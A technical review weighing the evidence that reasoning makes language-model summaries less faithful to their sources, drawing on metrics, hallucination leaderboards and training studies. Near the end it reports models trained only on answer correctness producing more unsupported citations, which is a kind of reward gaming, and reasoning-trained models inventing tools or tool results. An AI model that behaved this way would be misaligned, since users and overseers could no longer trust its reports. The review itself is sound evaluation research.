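Across all documents, the three reasoning-tuned models average 7.6 points higher on AlignScore than the eight prompting strategies. Without the scientific papers, they average only 1.2 points higher, and o3 scores below seven of the eight strategies. The result is similar when the prompt includes two worked examples. In that setting, GPT-5 averages 70.0, higher than every GPT-4.1 prompt, but without the scientific papers it scores about 68, roughly the same as decomposition.

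GPT-5 may still have a real advantage on scientific papers. It scored higher than the plain prompt on AlignScore (91.6 to 83.5), SummaC (48.6 to 45.5) and human ratings (4.50 to 4.15 out of 5). Its summaries were also longer (10.6% of the papers' length, compared with 6.5%), so it didn't gain its lead by leaving things out.

Even if GPT-5 wrote clearly more faithful summaries than GPT-4.1, that would not show that reasoning was the cause. GPT-5 is a newer model and might have done so without reasoning.

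### The claimed trade-off between quality and faithfulness

Built-in reasoning is the other half of the trade-off that Yuan and Zhang describe. In their account, it tends to strengthen grounding at the expense of quality, the opposite of prompted reasoning. Their evidence is the correlation of −0.685 across twelve systems:

r = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)² )

Here xᵢ is a system's average BERTScore, yᵢ is its average AlignScore, and x̄ and ȳ are the means over all systems. An r of −1 would mean that every system lies on a downward-sloping straight line, and an r of 0 would mean there is no linear relationship.

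The correlation depends on both the three reasoning-tuned models and the suspect scores for scientific papers. The table shows how it changes when each is removed. All figures except the first are new calculations from the published scores.

| Systems included | All eight document types | Without scientific papers |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | −0.69 | −0.31 |
| Only the nine GPT-4.1 prompts | −0.28 | +0.21 |

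With twelve unrelated points, chance would produce a correlation of 0.31 or stronger, positive or negative, about a third of the time. Among the nine prompts, even the sign of the correlation depends on one type of document. The p-value of 0.014 was also calculated as if the twelve systems were independent observations, although nine of them are the same model with different instructions.

The "quality" scores measure only how closely a summary resembles a human-written one, and layout alone can lower them. In the published example about cutting vegetables, GPT-5 wrote six bullet points even though the prompt forbade lists and bullets, while the reference and the other summaries are ordinary paragraphs. GPT-5's BERTScore on how-to articles was 79.5, compared with 83.9 for GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt. If GPT-5 often used bullets, some of that gap may be due to layout.

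The trade-off was different in the human ratings. GPT-5 scored higher than the plain prompt on faithfulness and completeness but much lower on conciseness (3.17 versus 4.03), and both had the same overall average of 4.02.

### Three pairs of models on conversations

Jin and colleagues compared each reasoning-tuned model with the most similar counterpart they could find. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are the best match because they share a base model. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B come from the same family and are the same size. They also paired o1 with GPT-4o, assuming that the two share a foundation, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

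The non-reasoning models won on almost every measure for online chats, everyday spoken dialogues, Chinese customer-service conversations and meetings. But nearly all the measures compare a summary with a human-written reference. The exception is a version of *BARTScore* that uses the conversation itself. It takes a language model called BART and measures how probable BART finds each word of the summary, given the conversation x and the words before it:

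BARTScore = (1/m) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x)

The summary has m tokens, y₁ to yₘ. A score closer to zero is better. Each cell below lists the reasoning-tuned model first.

| Pair | Chats, ROUGE-1 | Chats, BARTScore | Spoken dialogues, ROUGE-1 | Spoken dialogues, BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 / GPT-4o | 45.1 / 47.0 | −2.17 / −2.08 | 38.0 / 40.8 | −2.05 / −2.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 / V3 | 43.9 / 47.2 | −2.40 / −2.03 | 37.6 / 41.5 | −2.40 / −1.92 |
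| QwQ-32B / Qwen2.5-32B | 43.6 / 44.9 | −2.31 / −2.17 | 36.1 / 39.2 | −2.51 / −2.17 |

The largest difference is between the DeepSeek models on spoken dialogues, where V3 scored −1.92 and R1 scored −2.40. With natural logarithms, these scores mean that BART gave the words of V3's summaries a typical probability of about 15%, and the words of R1's about 9%. The gap between o1 and GPT-4o is small, and which of them scores higher varies. On customer-service conversations, R1 and QwQ-32B again scored below their counterparts on every kind of summary, though by 0.12 at most, and o1 scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on summaries of the customer's side.

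An accurate summary can get a low BARTScore because BART may assign a low probability to a paraphrase that uses unexpected words. The reasoning-tuned models' summaries contained a higher share of new words in all twelve comparisons (three pairs on four collections). On meetings, 59% of the words in R1's summaries were new, compared with 45% for V3. The scores therefore can't separate looser wording from weaker grounding.

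Summary length differed less consistently. QwQ-32B's meeting summaries averaged 312 words, compared with 176 for Qwen2.5-32B and 65 for the reference summaries, but R1's were shorter than V3's. The paper doesn't score meeting summaries against their source documents, and the rows meant to show overall meeting results are identical to those for committee meetings.

Jin and colleagues also had language models rank the six systems' summaries of 100 chats. One of the criteria was consistency, defined as reporting the chat accurately with no unsupported details. They turned the rankings into a score s for each system, using a model in which system i beats system j with probability

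P(i beats j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ))

V3 did better than R1 on consistency and Qwen2.5-32B did better than QwQ-32B, while GPT-4o and o1 were about equal. This agrees with the BARTScores, but the three judges were V3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B, so each ranked its own summaries against other models' summaries. The judges were also instructed to rank summaries by how well they matched the human-written reference, so a summary could rank lower for including accurate details that the reference leaves out.

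The paper's one detailed example is weak evidence that R1 makes factual errors. In a chat about a car accident, Oli writes that he was trying to get to the Circle Mall. Jin and colleagues mark this detail as a possible hallucination in R1's reasoning, although it is in the chat. R1's final summary places the accident near the mall, which the chat only implies, but the human reference does the same. The summary is wordier than V3's, which gives only the street and the fact that no one died. It probably also took longer to produce, since R1 averages about 22 seconds for chats and V3 about 3.

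### Vectara's hallucination rates

The most widely quoted figures come from Vectara, which sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations. In *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, Vectara used its own detector, HHEM, and found hallucinations in 14.3% of R1's article summaries and 3.9% of V3's. It also scored the summaries with pairs of language models, following Google's method for FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that tests whether answers are supported by a long document.

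| Scored by | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 14.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.9% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

All four methods rate R1 as less faithful than V3, but the judges put its error rate at about one and a half times V3's, not four times. For the OpenAI models, HHEM rates GPT-4o as more faithful than o1, while all three pairs of judges rate o1 as more faithful.

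The test used about 1,000 articles, so o1 and GPT-4o differ by only five to nine summaries, which could easily be chance. The judges' figures for R1 and V3 differ by 11 to 14 summaries, which could also be chance. The three pairs of judges don't provide independent confirmation, because each judge is in two pairs.

HHEM's gap, by contrast, is about 104 summaries, far too many to be due to chance, so either HHEM caught many errors that the judges missed or it wrongly flagged many faithful summaries. Vectara suggests that HHEM may be the better detector, but the comparison includes no human labels to settle this. In Tamber and colleagues' tests on four human-labelled datasets, the open version of HHEM matched the human labels less often than GPT-4o did.

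HHEM gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is fully consistent with the source. The median was almost the same for R1 (0.91) and V3 (0.93), but R1 had a lower mean (0.82 compared with 0.92) and its scores varied far more. R1 seems to have written mostly good summaries and a minority that HHEM scored very badly, rather than the many borderline summaries that Vectara suggests. If the R1 summaries that passed averaged about 0.9, the ones that HHEM flagged must have averaged about 0.34, well below the cutoff of 0.5.

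Vectara considers it too early to conclude that reasoning makes models hallucinate more, and suggests that more careful training might have prevented R1's decline.

Vectara has since rebuilt its leaderboard with about 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. The new prompt forbids inference and outside knowledge and limits the summary to 20% of the article's length. Vectara published the first results just after Gemini 3 Pro came out, so they don't cover the leading models of late 2026.

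| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 | Above 10% each |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% |

Models from Mistral, DeepSeek (V3.2) and IBM were close behind Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With this many articles, sampling error is below one percentage point, so the differences between the top and bottom of the table are not due to chance. But HHEM is the only scorer, and the models differ in developer, size and training. A small model could also beat a larger one by copying more from the articles.

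GPT-5 can have both a hallucination rate above 10% in Vectara's test and high AlignScores in Yuan and Zhang's study, because AlignScore is an average, while Vectara counts how many summaries fall below a cutoff. A model that writes one bad summary in ten can still have a high average. Vectara also used different articles, and found higher hallucination rates on the longer and more complex ones.

### One model with different thinking budgets

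Changing how much a single model reasons avoids most of these problems, because its knowledge and training stay the same. Yuan and Zhang did this with GPT-5 on how-to articles, scientific papers and tables, raising its reasoning setting from minimal to high. They report that as the setting rose, AlignScore fell, SummaC fell less, and ROUGE and BERTScore stayed about the same, a pattern they call over-thinking.

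This is the best evidence that more reasoning can make summaries less faithful, but it relies on two automatic metrics and one run over 100 documents of each type. A model that reasons for longer might also reword more, which would lower both scores even if every statement were accurate. Human ratings of GPT-5's summaries at the lowest and highest settings would help to rule that out, but the raters saw summaries from only one setting.

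The result doesn't fully hold for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yuan and Zhang tested it with thinking budgets of 0, 256 and 1,024 tokens, using the plain prompt each time.

| Documents and metric | No thinking | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, AlignScore | 49.2 | 61.6 | 52.8 |
| News articles, SummaC | 32.2 | 32.8 | 31.8 |
| Scientific papers, AlignScore | 87.8 | 97.6 | 74.7 |
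| Scientific papers, SummaC | 48.3 | 47.6 | 53.2 |
| Tables, AlignScore | 98.9 | 99.4 | 98.7 |
| Tables, SummaC | 30.7 | 29.4 | 29.6 |

For all three types of document, AlignScore rose between no thinking and the small budget of 256 tokens, then fell at the large budget of 1,024. The large budget was still better than no thinking for news, but it was worse for scientific papers and about the same for tables. A study that tested only two of these settings could therefore conclude that thinking helps or that it harms, depending on which two it chose.

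The two metrics also conflict where the change is largest. When the budget for scientific papers rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, AlignScore fell by 23 points and SummaC rose by almost 6. ROUGE also fell, from 22.8 to 19.5, so the summaries probably changed, but it isn't clear whether they became less faithful. AlignScore had already given odd results on scientific papers in the main experiment.

A token budget guides or limits a model's reasoning but doesn't measure it, since the model may stop early if the task seems easy. Raising the budget from 256 to 1,024 tokens could therefore add a lot of reasoning for a scientific paper and almost none for a short table. Reporting the number of reasoning tokens the model used would make the comparison easier to interpret.

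### Thinking budgets when answers have to come from a record

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, tested newer models at several settings. In their benchmark, a model reads a text record of a small simulated world and answers questions about it rather than writing a summary. The benchmark automatically checks the answers against the world's true state.

The part closest to reporting on a document uses logs from a computer terminal, where a user types commands and reads the results. Each log runs to tens of thousands of characters. A model has to answer 529 questions, such as whether a file existed at a certain point, and sometimes the right answer is that the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. Another part has 839 questions about *gridworlds*, simple maps with rooms, doors, fire and water. The model has to work out what is where and what would happen next.

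The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, so lower is better.

| Thinking | Terminal logs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Terminal logs, GPT-5.5 | Gridworlds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gridworlds, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8 | 13.6 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Low | 19.7 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 5.0 |
| Medium | 17.8 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| High | 16.1 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| Highest | 13.8 | 4.7 | 8.1 | Not tested |

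On terminal logs, thinking helped both models. Claude improved with each increase in thinking, while GPT-5.5 made most of its gain at the lowest setting, and its higher settings differed by about a dozen questions at most. The gains were especially large on questions whose answer is written directly in the log. On these questions, Claude's error rate fell from 25.7% without thinking to 9.5% at the highest setting, and GPT-5.5's fell from 18.1% to 1% or less.

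The first step in GPT-5.5's results may overstate the benefit, because Liu and colleagues allowed standard models 256 tokens of output and thinking models about 16,000. They warn that this difference partly explains the gap between the two groups. It is harder to attribute Claude's results to the token limits, since its error rate fell steadily from the low setting to the highest, by a total of 5.9 points, or about 31 questions.

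Recognising when the log doesn't contain the answer remained difficult. Claude's accuracy on these questions was 58.7% without thinking and between 61.5% and 64.4% with it. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 80.8% without thinking, between 76.9% and 78.6% at three of the four other settings, and 84.3% at the high setting. Liu and colleagues take the drops as a sign that reasoning interferes with a model's ability to hold back from answering. The evidence is thin, because there are only about 104 such questions and the largest drop amounts to four of them. The skill still matters for faithfulness, because a model that fills gaps in a log may also fill gaps in a document.

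In the gridworlds, thinking made almost no difference to GPT-5.5 and made Claude slightly worse overall. Claude's error rate on questions about cause and effect rose from 19.7% without thinking to 27.1% at the highest setting. On questions about what was directly visible, it fell from 2.8% to about 1% at the medium and high settings. The cause-and-effect questions, such as predicting which rooms will flood, are closer to puzzles, while summarizing mostly involves reporting what a page contains, as the questions about visible things do.

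Thinking did reduce errors on questions about chess positions and games. GPT-5.5's error rate fell from 48.3% to 0.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 39.7% to 19.8%. Even for a single model, then, the effect of thinking on how accurately it handles the information in its prompt varies by task. Thinking helped Claude with chess and terminal logs but slightly harmed it in the gridworlds.

Each of these questions has a single checkable answer. This makes the scoring far more reliable than AlignScore, but also makes the task more like the mathematics problems on which reasoning first proved useful. Searching through the text may help a model find one fact in a long log without similarly helping it condense the log into a paragraph.

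### Has anyone shown that better reasoning lowers reliability?

Many people suspect a general trade-off, in which training or prompting a model to reason better makes it less reliable about facts. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, looked for a study that demonstrates one. They set out a strict test for any single change to a model or its settings. Let ΔR be the resulting change in reasoning ability and ΔF the change in factual reliability, which in their usage includes support from a supplied source. The trade-off holds if

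ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F

where δ_R and δ_F are the smallest differences worth caring about, fixed in advance. Everything else has to match. An experiment on thinking time must use the same version of the model, and an experiment on training must start from the same base model. Both versions must face the same questions and the same scorer, and the results must be clear enough to rule out chance on both measures together.

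None of the 58 sources that Yu and colleagues reviewed met this test, even after the reviewers dropped the requirements for preset thresholds and reported uncertainty. Comparisons of reasoning and non-reasoning systems failed because they used different versions of a model and outputs with different amounts of detail. One study switched thinking on and off in the same Qwen3 model, but it also changed the prompts and sampling settings. Accuracy in that study rose overall, although some correct answers became wrong.

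This finding is about how researchers have designed their studies. Yu and colleagues state that it leaves the trade-off unresolved and doesn't show that reasoning is harmless. An equally strict search for proof that reasoning improves factual reliability might also find too little.

Their test also requires more evidence than someone who summarises documents needs. Because it is meant to detect a trade-off, it requires a gain in reasoning ability as well as a loss in reliability. Yuan and Zhang's experiment with GPT-5 would fail because it lacks a separate measure of reasoning ability. But if a higher setting makes GPT-5's summaries less faithful, a lawyer has reason to choose a lower one, regardless of how it affects the model's mathematics. The experiment's unreliable metrics and single run are the weaknesses that matter for that choice.

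Another survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), instead concludes that growing evidence suggests reasoning models hallucinate more. In one study it cites, however, models hallucinated less after developers trained them on worked demonstrations and then rewarded correct answers, but more after either stage alone. A second study found that the reward stage often increased hallucinations even after training on demonstrations.

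Much of this evidence comes from closed-book questions, which test how well models recall facts without a document to consult. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, for example, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) found no consistent benefit from longer thinking in most of the 14 models they tested on such questions. DeepSeek-R1 is a reason not to apply these findings to summaries. Its developers used both demonstrations and rewards, the combination linked to fewer hallucinations in the more favorable study. Yet when the source was in the prompt, Vectara measured a higher error rate for R1 than for V3 with every method it tried.

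## Why might reasoning lead a model away from its source?

Researchers have proposed at least six ways reasoning could make an output less faithful. Several can apply to the same summary, and they call for different remedies. For example, less reasoning should help if a model drifts from the document during a long trace, but it may make no difference if the model has been trained to add background.

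### Intermediate steps can lose a condition

If a model writes notes on a document and then writes the summary from the notes alone, it can't recover anything the notes leave out. Information theory states this as an inequality. For a document D, notes N, and a summary S that depends on D only through N,

I(D; S) ≤ I(D; N)

where I is the amount of information that one text carries about another. The model can fill a gap with a guess, but it has nothing to check the guess against. Conditions and exceptions should therefore disappear most often when the last prompt leaves out the document.

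Yuan and Zhang's example about cutting vegetables fits this prediction. Decomposition turned the length advised for cooking into a general rule. The plain prompt, self-consistency and GPT-5 all worked from the whole article and kept the distinction. But extract-to-abstract also had the whole article and left out the cooking length, so access to the document doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

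The cause can't be determined from one article, particularly since the human-written reference also omits the condition, so people evidently make this mistake without working from chunks. A direct test would be to add the article to the merging prompt and check whether the output then includes the condition.

Similar errors are common in written reasoning. In *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), ten models answered questions step by step from supplied passages, and people checked every step in 437 of the traces. The error categories include ignoring an exception stated in the passage and generalising from a qualified statement, as in the vegetable example. Depending on the dataset, 29% to 49% of the steps were unfaithful to the passage. The usual rates are probably lower, because the researchers chose traces on which LLM judges had disagreed. *GRACE* also has no answers written without reasoning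 for comparison, so the errors may come from the difficulty of the questions rather than from writing in steps.

### Errors in the trace can carry over

A false statement in the reasoning trace can end up in the summary. If this happens often, errors in the summary should appear first in the trace, and another model given the same trace should repeat them.

Jin and colleagues illustrate the idea with the chat about a car accident. They describe a possible hallucination about the Circle Mall spreading from DeepSeek-R1's trace to its summary, but the phrase they mark is accurate. The unsupported detail comes later in the trace, when R1 lists the main points and places the accident *near* the mall. R1 repeats that detail in a draft and in the final summary.

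So a detail did pass from the trace to the output, but it was a reasonable inference that the writer of the reference summary also made. Jin and colleagues attribute the summary's wordiness to reasoning, but the trace suggests another explanation. The trace includes the observation that the example summaries in the prompt mention who is involved, and R1 then names all three speakers, so it may have been imitating the examples.

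Jin and colleagues also had three language models rate R1's traces for 100 chats, partly on whether each step was grounded in the chat. The ratings had little correlation with summary quality. This is only weak evidence against the idea that bad traces cause bad summaries, because most traces scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for grounding and so differed very little.

A better test comes from Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, which describes an experiment that gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3.

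| System | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, given R1's reasoning | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, told "Let's think step-by-step" | 1.5% |

If R1's errors came from its traces, V3 should have repeated some of them when given those traces, but V3's error rate didn't rise. V3 might have ignored the traces, and it was instructed to write a concise summary, which leaves less room for mistakes. Even so, the result is hard to explain if R1 simply copied errors from its traces.

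The last row is one of the better results in favour of a reasoning prompt. On roughly 1,000 articles, a fall from 3.9% to 1.5% amounts to about 24 summaries, a bigger difference than chance would usually produce. Vectara doesn't report whether these summaries were shorter or copied more of the article, and either could have lowered the rate.

Errors do seem to persist in other kinds of reasoning. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) examined ten reasoning models on mathematics and science problems and found that long failed attempts influence later steps even after the model backtracks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) cites work in which reasoning models amplified errors in their traces instead of correcting them. However, 49.5% of the GRACE traces with an unfaithful step still ended in the correct answer.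 Errors might carry over into summaries more often than into short answers, because a summary may report the content of every step.

### Reasoning can bring in true background knowledge

While reasoning about a document, a model may recall related facts and include them in its output. This should lead to more additions that are true but absent from the source, but not necessarily to more contradictions.

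R1's errors show this pattern. Given a short text about the television show *Weekly Idol*, R1 called it South Korean, which is true but not in the text. It also described the film *Rio* as animated, and it named COVID-19 when an article mentioned only "the disease".

Vectara had five people review 50 pairs of summaries, each pair with one by R1 and one by V3. As in FaithBench, "benign" describes an addition that is true or sensible and that a reader would accept.

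| Model | Summaries with a hallucination | Benign | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 | 7 | 12 |

The models made almost the same number of harmful errors, and nearly all the difference between them came from benign additions. The totals exaggerate that difference, however, because Vectara chose pairs in which its detector, HHEM, had flagged only one of the two summaries. Given the overall rates, the flagged summary would be R1's in at least 79% of such pairs. If HHEM is especially likely to flag true additions, the selection would also have increased their share.

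These labels help explain why R1's error rate was almost four times V3's when measured by HHEM, but only about one and a half times V3's when measured by LLM judges. On R1's 50 summaries, HHEM agreed with the human reviewers 88% of the time. An LLM judge with a simple prompt agreed 14% of the time, barely more than the 8% it would have got by approving every summary. When Vectara told the judge to check one sentence at a time, agreement rose to 78%. The judges in the earlier comparison had probably failed to flag many true additions.

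It is less clear that reasoning caused R1's additions. V3 did not hallucinate more when it reasoned step by step or used R1's reasoning. Vectara concludes that R1 "overhelps" and suspects that its training is the cause, but didn't test this. A useful first step would be to check whether "South Korean" appears in R1's reasoning trace before it appears in the summary.

Liu and colleagues suggest a related explanation for their results on simulated worlds. To predict what will happen next, a model has to imagine events that aren't in the record, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to invent them. With thinking, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on questions about cause and effect rose from 20.1% to 25.2%, while its error rate on directly visible facts fell from 3.7% to 1.7%. If they are right, reasoning should do more harm on tasks that call for inference than on tasks that only involve reporting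 what a document contains.

### Reasoning can lead to more rewording

A model that works through a document in its own words may reuse those words in the summary. The more it rewords the source, the more chances it has to change the meaning. Automatic metrics also tend to penalise accurate rewording.

The evidence on whether reasoning-tuned models reword more looks contradictory. Yuan and Zhang describe o1, o3 and GPT-5 as relatively extractive, meaning they stay close to the source's wording, but Jin and colleagues found more new words in the summaries of all three reasoning-tuned models they tested. The table gives the percentage of new words, with the reasoning-tuned model first.

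| Pair | Chats | Spoken dialogues | Customer service | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 / GPT-4o | 68 / 65 | 60 / 59 | 48 / 45 | 48 / 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 / V3 | 70 / 66 | 62 / 58 | 49 / 42 | 59 / 45 |
| QwQ-32B / Qwen2.5-32B | 69 / 67 | 66 / 61 | 52 / 46 | 61 / 47 |

The two findings can both be true. Yuan and Zhang tested only OpenAI models, and the OpenAI pair has the smallest gap in three of the four columns here. They also compared those models mainly with GPT-4.1 under reasoning prompts, some of which increase rewording. A model could reword more than GPT-4o but less than GPT-4.1 with a planning prompt. The two findings also come from different documents.

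Rewording could plausibly explain some of R1's lower scores. In Ladhak and colleagues' experiment with headlines, human faithfulness ratings fell by about half a point for each point of coverage lost. R1's coverage was 4 points below V3's on chats and 16 points below on meetings. At the same rate, faithfulness would fall by about 2 points on chats and 8 on meetings. But the rate comes from a much older model, so this estimate shows only that the effect might be large enough to matter.

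Yuan and Zhang report that more reworded summaries have lower SummaC scores, but they base this on averages for five groups of systems, and rewording can't fully explain the differences between prompts. Summaries from self-consistency and iterative refinement are reworded about as little as those from the plain prompt, yet they average 31.4 on SummaC, compared with 34.1 for the plain prompt. Summaries from prompts that add material such as citations or extracted sentences are reworded more but average 33.1.

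### A long trace can draw attention away from the document

Language models use a mechanism called *attention* to decide how much each earlier token influences the next one. The attention weights add up to 1, so every token of reasoning competes with the document. If a model spread its attention evenly, a document of P tokens followed by t tokens of reasoning would receive

P / (P + t)

of the total. After 2,000 tokens of reasoning, a 700-token news article would receive 26% and a 6,500-token scientific paper 76%. Long traces should therefore do most harm to summaries of short documents.

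A prompt's influence fades as more text follows it, even though real models don't spread attention evenly. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave models two different prompts followed by the same text and measured how far the models' internal states still differed. After t tokens, the difference was roughly proportional to t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 in layers after the first. In those layers, the difference fell to about 20% to 28% of its previous size each time the text became ten times longer. But the models were small, and the added text was human writing unrelated to the prompts. A reasoning trace usually repeats parts of the document, which could renew the document's influence.

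Other researchers have measured attention during reasoning. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) found that when reasoning made models worse at following instructions, their attention to the relevant parts of the prompt was generally lower while they answered. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found that attention to an image fell as reasoning about it grew longer. A study of Take-along Visual Conditioning (2025) found the same decline, but also found that removing the image partway through reasoning reduced performance by only 2.2%. The models may have been making little use of the image by then, or they may have already written down the information the task required.

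Low attention doesn't prove that a model has lost the information, and Xiang warns that attention weights are a misleading guide to what a model uses. *Attention Reveals More Than Tokens* (2025) found the reverse problem in long documents, where the models' attention picked out relevant facts that their written reasoning missed.

Tests of what models can still do after reasoning are more informative. In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) gave models a long table of numbered keys and random values. In one test, the prompt named the key. In another, the model had to solve a mathematics problem to find it. In a third, they interrupted the model after it had solved the problem, supplied the correct key in the table's format, and let it fill in the value. The figures are percentages of correct values for prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

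| Model | Key given | Key found by reasoning | Key supplied after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 27.1 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 | 33.0 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 82.2 | 47.6 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 72.9 | 53.4 | 52.5 |

After reasoning, the models often failed to copy a value even when they had the right key. This is strong evidence that reasoning can interfere with reading from a prompt, at least in small models. Whitecross and Rahimi suggest that related text in the reasoning trace distracts the models. Simple competition for attention between the reasoning and the prompt doesn't explain the failures. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B wrote only about 236 more tokens of reasoning when it had to find the key. If attention were spread evenly, a 4,000-token prompt would still receive 94% of it.

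Copying random strings also differs from summarising. Whitecross and Rahimi trained models to pause and copy exact passages from the prompt. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy after reasoning from 23.0% to 97.6% on the shorter prompts. On a test of long summaries, the same training raised Qwen's score only from 41.3 to 44.0 and lowered Llama's from 39.2 to 31.0. Those scores measure more than faithfulness, but they suggest copying wasn't the main obstacle to good summaries.

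Two other studies make the picture less clear. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models misread the context less often than standard ones on logic questions (32.8% and 39.8%) and mathematics (19.8% and 22.9%), and about as often on a third benchmark. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) found that chain-of-thought prompting did worst compared with direct answers on the items with the longest reasoning. Direct answers were also worse on those items, so long reasoning is partly a sign of a hard question. The study also measures each loss as a percentage of the direct-answer score, which makes the same loss look bigger on hard items. For example, a 5-point drop is about 6% of a score of 80 but 12.5% of a score of 40.

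### Training can reward answers and ignore their support

When developers reward only correct final answers, a model that answers from memory and attaches a loosely related citation gets the same reward as one that reads the source carefully. Such training should therefore raise accuracy but leave faithfulness unchanged or make it worse.

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model that searches medical sources, lists its evidence and answers a question.

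| Training | Correct answers | Claims with missing or unsupportive citations |
|---|---|---|
| Worked demonstrations only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Then rewarded for correct answers | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Then rewarded for correct answers with supported evidence | 75.1% | 4.7% |

Rewarding only correct answers almost doubled the share of badly supported claims. The third version used a gate:

reward = correct × gate + other terms

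"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gate is 1 only if an NLI model finds that each claim's citations support it well enough, so a right answer with one unsupported claim earns no reward for correctness. The other terms reward stronger support and relevant searches and discourage unnecessary ones. Without that last part, the model could attach many sources to each claim to raise the chance that one fits.

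This is the clearest evidence that the choice of reward can damage or restore faithfulness. It doesn't apply directly to summaries, because this model chose its own sources. Chen and colleagues argue that a model controlling both the search and the answer has shortcuts that don't exist when someone supplies the document. Most of the questions also had short, checkable answers that the model might have learned in training.

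Even when rewarding a model only for its answers doesn't teach bad habits, it can also fail to teach the model to use a supplied document. Training on outcomes can teach a new action only after the model has tried it and succeeded often enough. Suppose an answer depends on four passages in a long document, and the model picks out each one 30% of the time. It will find all four in only 0.8% of attempts (0.3⁴), so it rarely earns a reward for finding any of them. *LongRLVR* (2026) develops this argument formally and proposes rewarding the choice of passages as well. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) makes a similar point about models whose prior beliefs conflict with the evidence.

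Experiments with supplied documents support adding a reward for using the source faithfully. When Whitecross and Rahimi removed their reward for copying the right evidence, one model's average score across ten types of task fell from 71.3 to 65.5. Pham and colleagues improved accuracy and the reliability of the reasoning by rewarding steps that were faithful to the supplied passages. Both studies mainly concern tasks with checkable answers, not summaries.

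The reward may do more harm when the model also reasons. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a model to use software tools, with the same data and reward, but required only one to reason before acting. They then gave the models tasks that required a tool when none was available. The original model invented a tool or its results in 34.8% of cases. The figure rose to 41.4% after training without reasoning and to 90.2% after training with it. The version that reasoned also became much better at the training task, so it may have invented tools more often because it had learned more thoroughly to use them. Inventing a missing tool resembles filling a gap in a document, but they didn't test whether the same training makes summaries less faithful.
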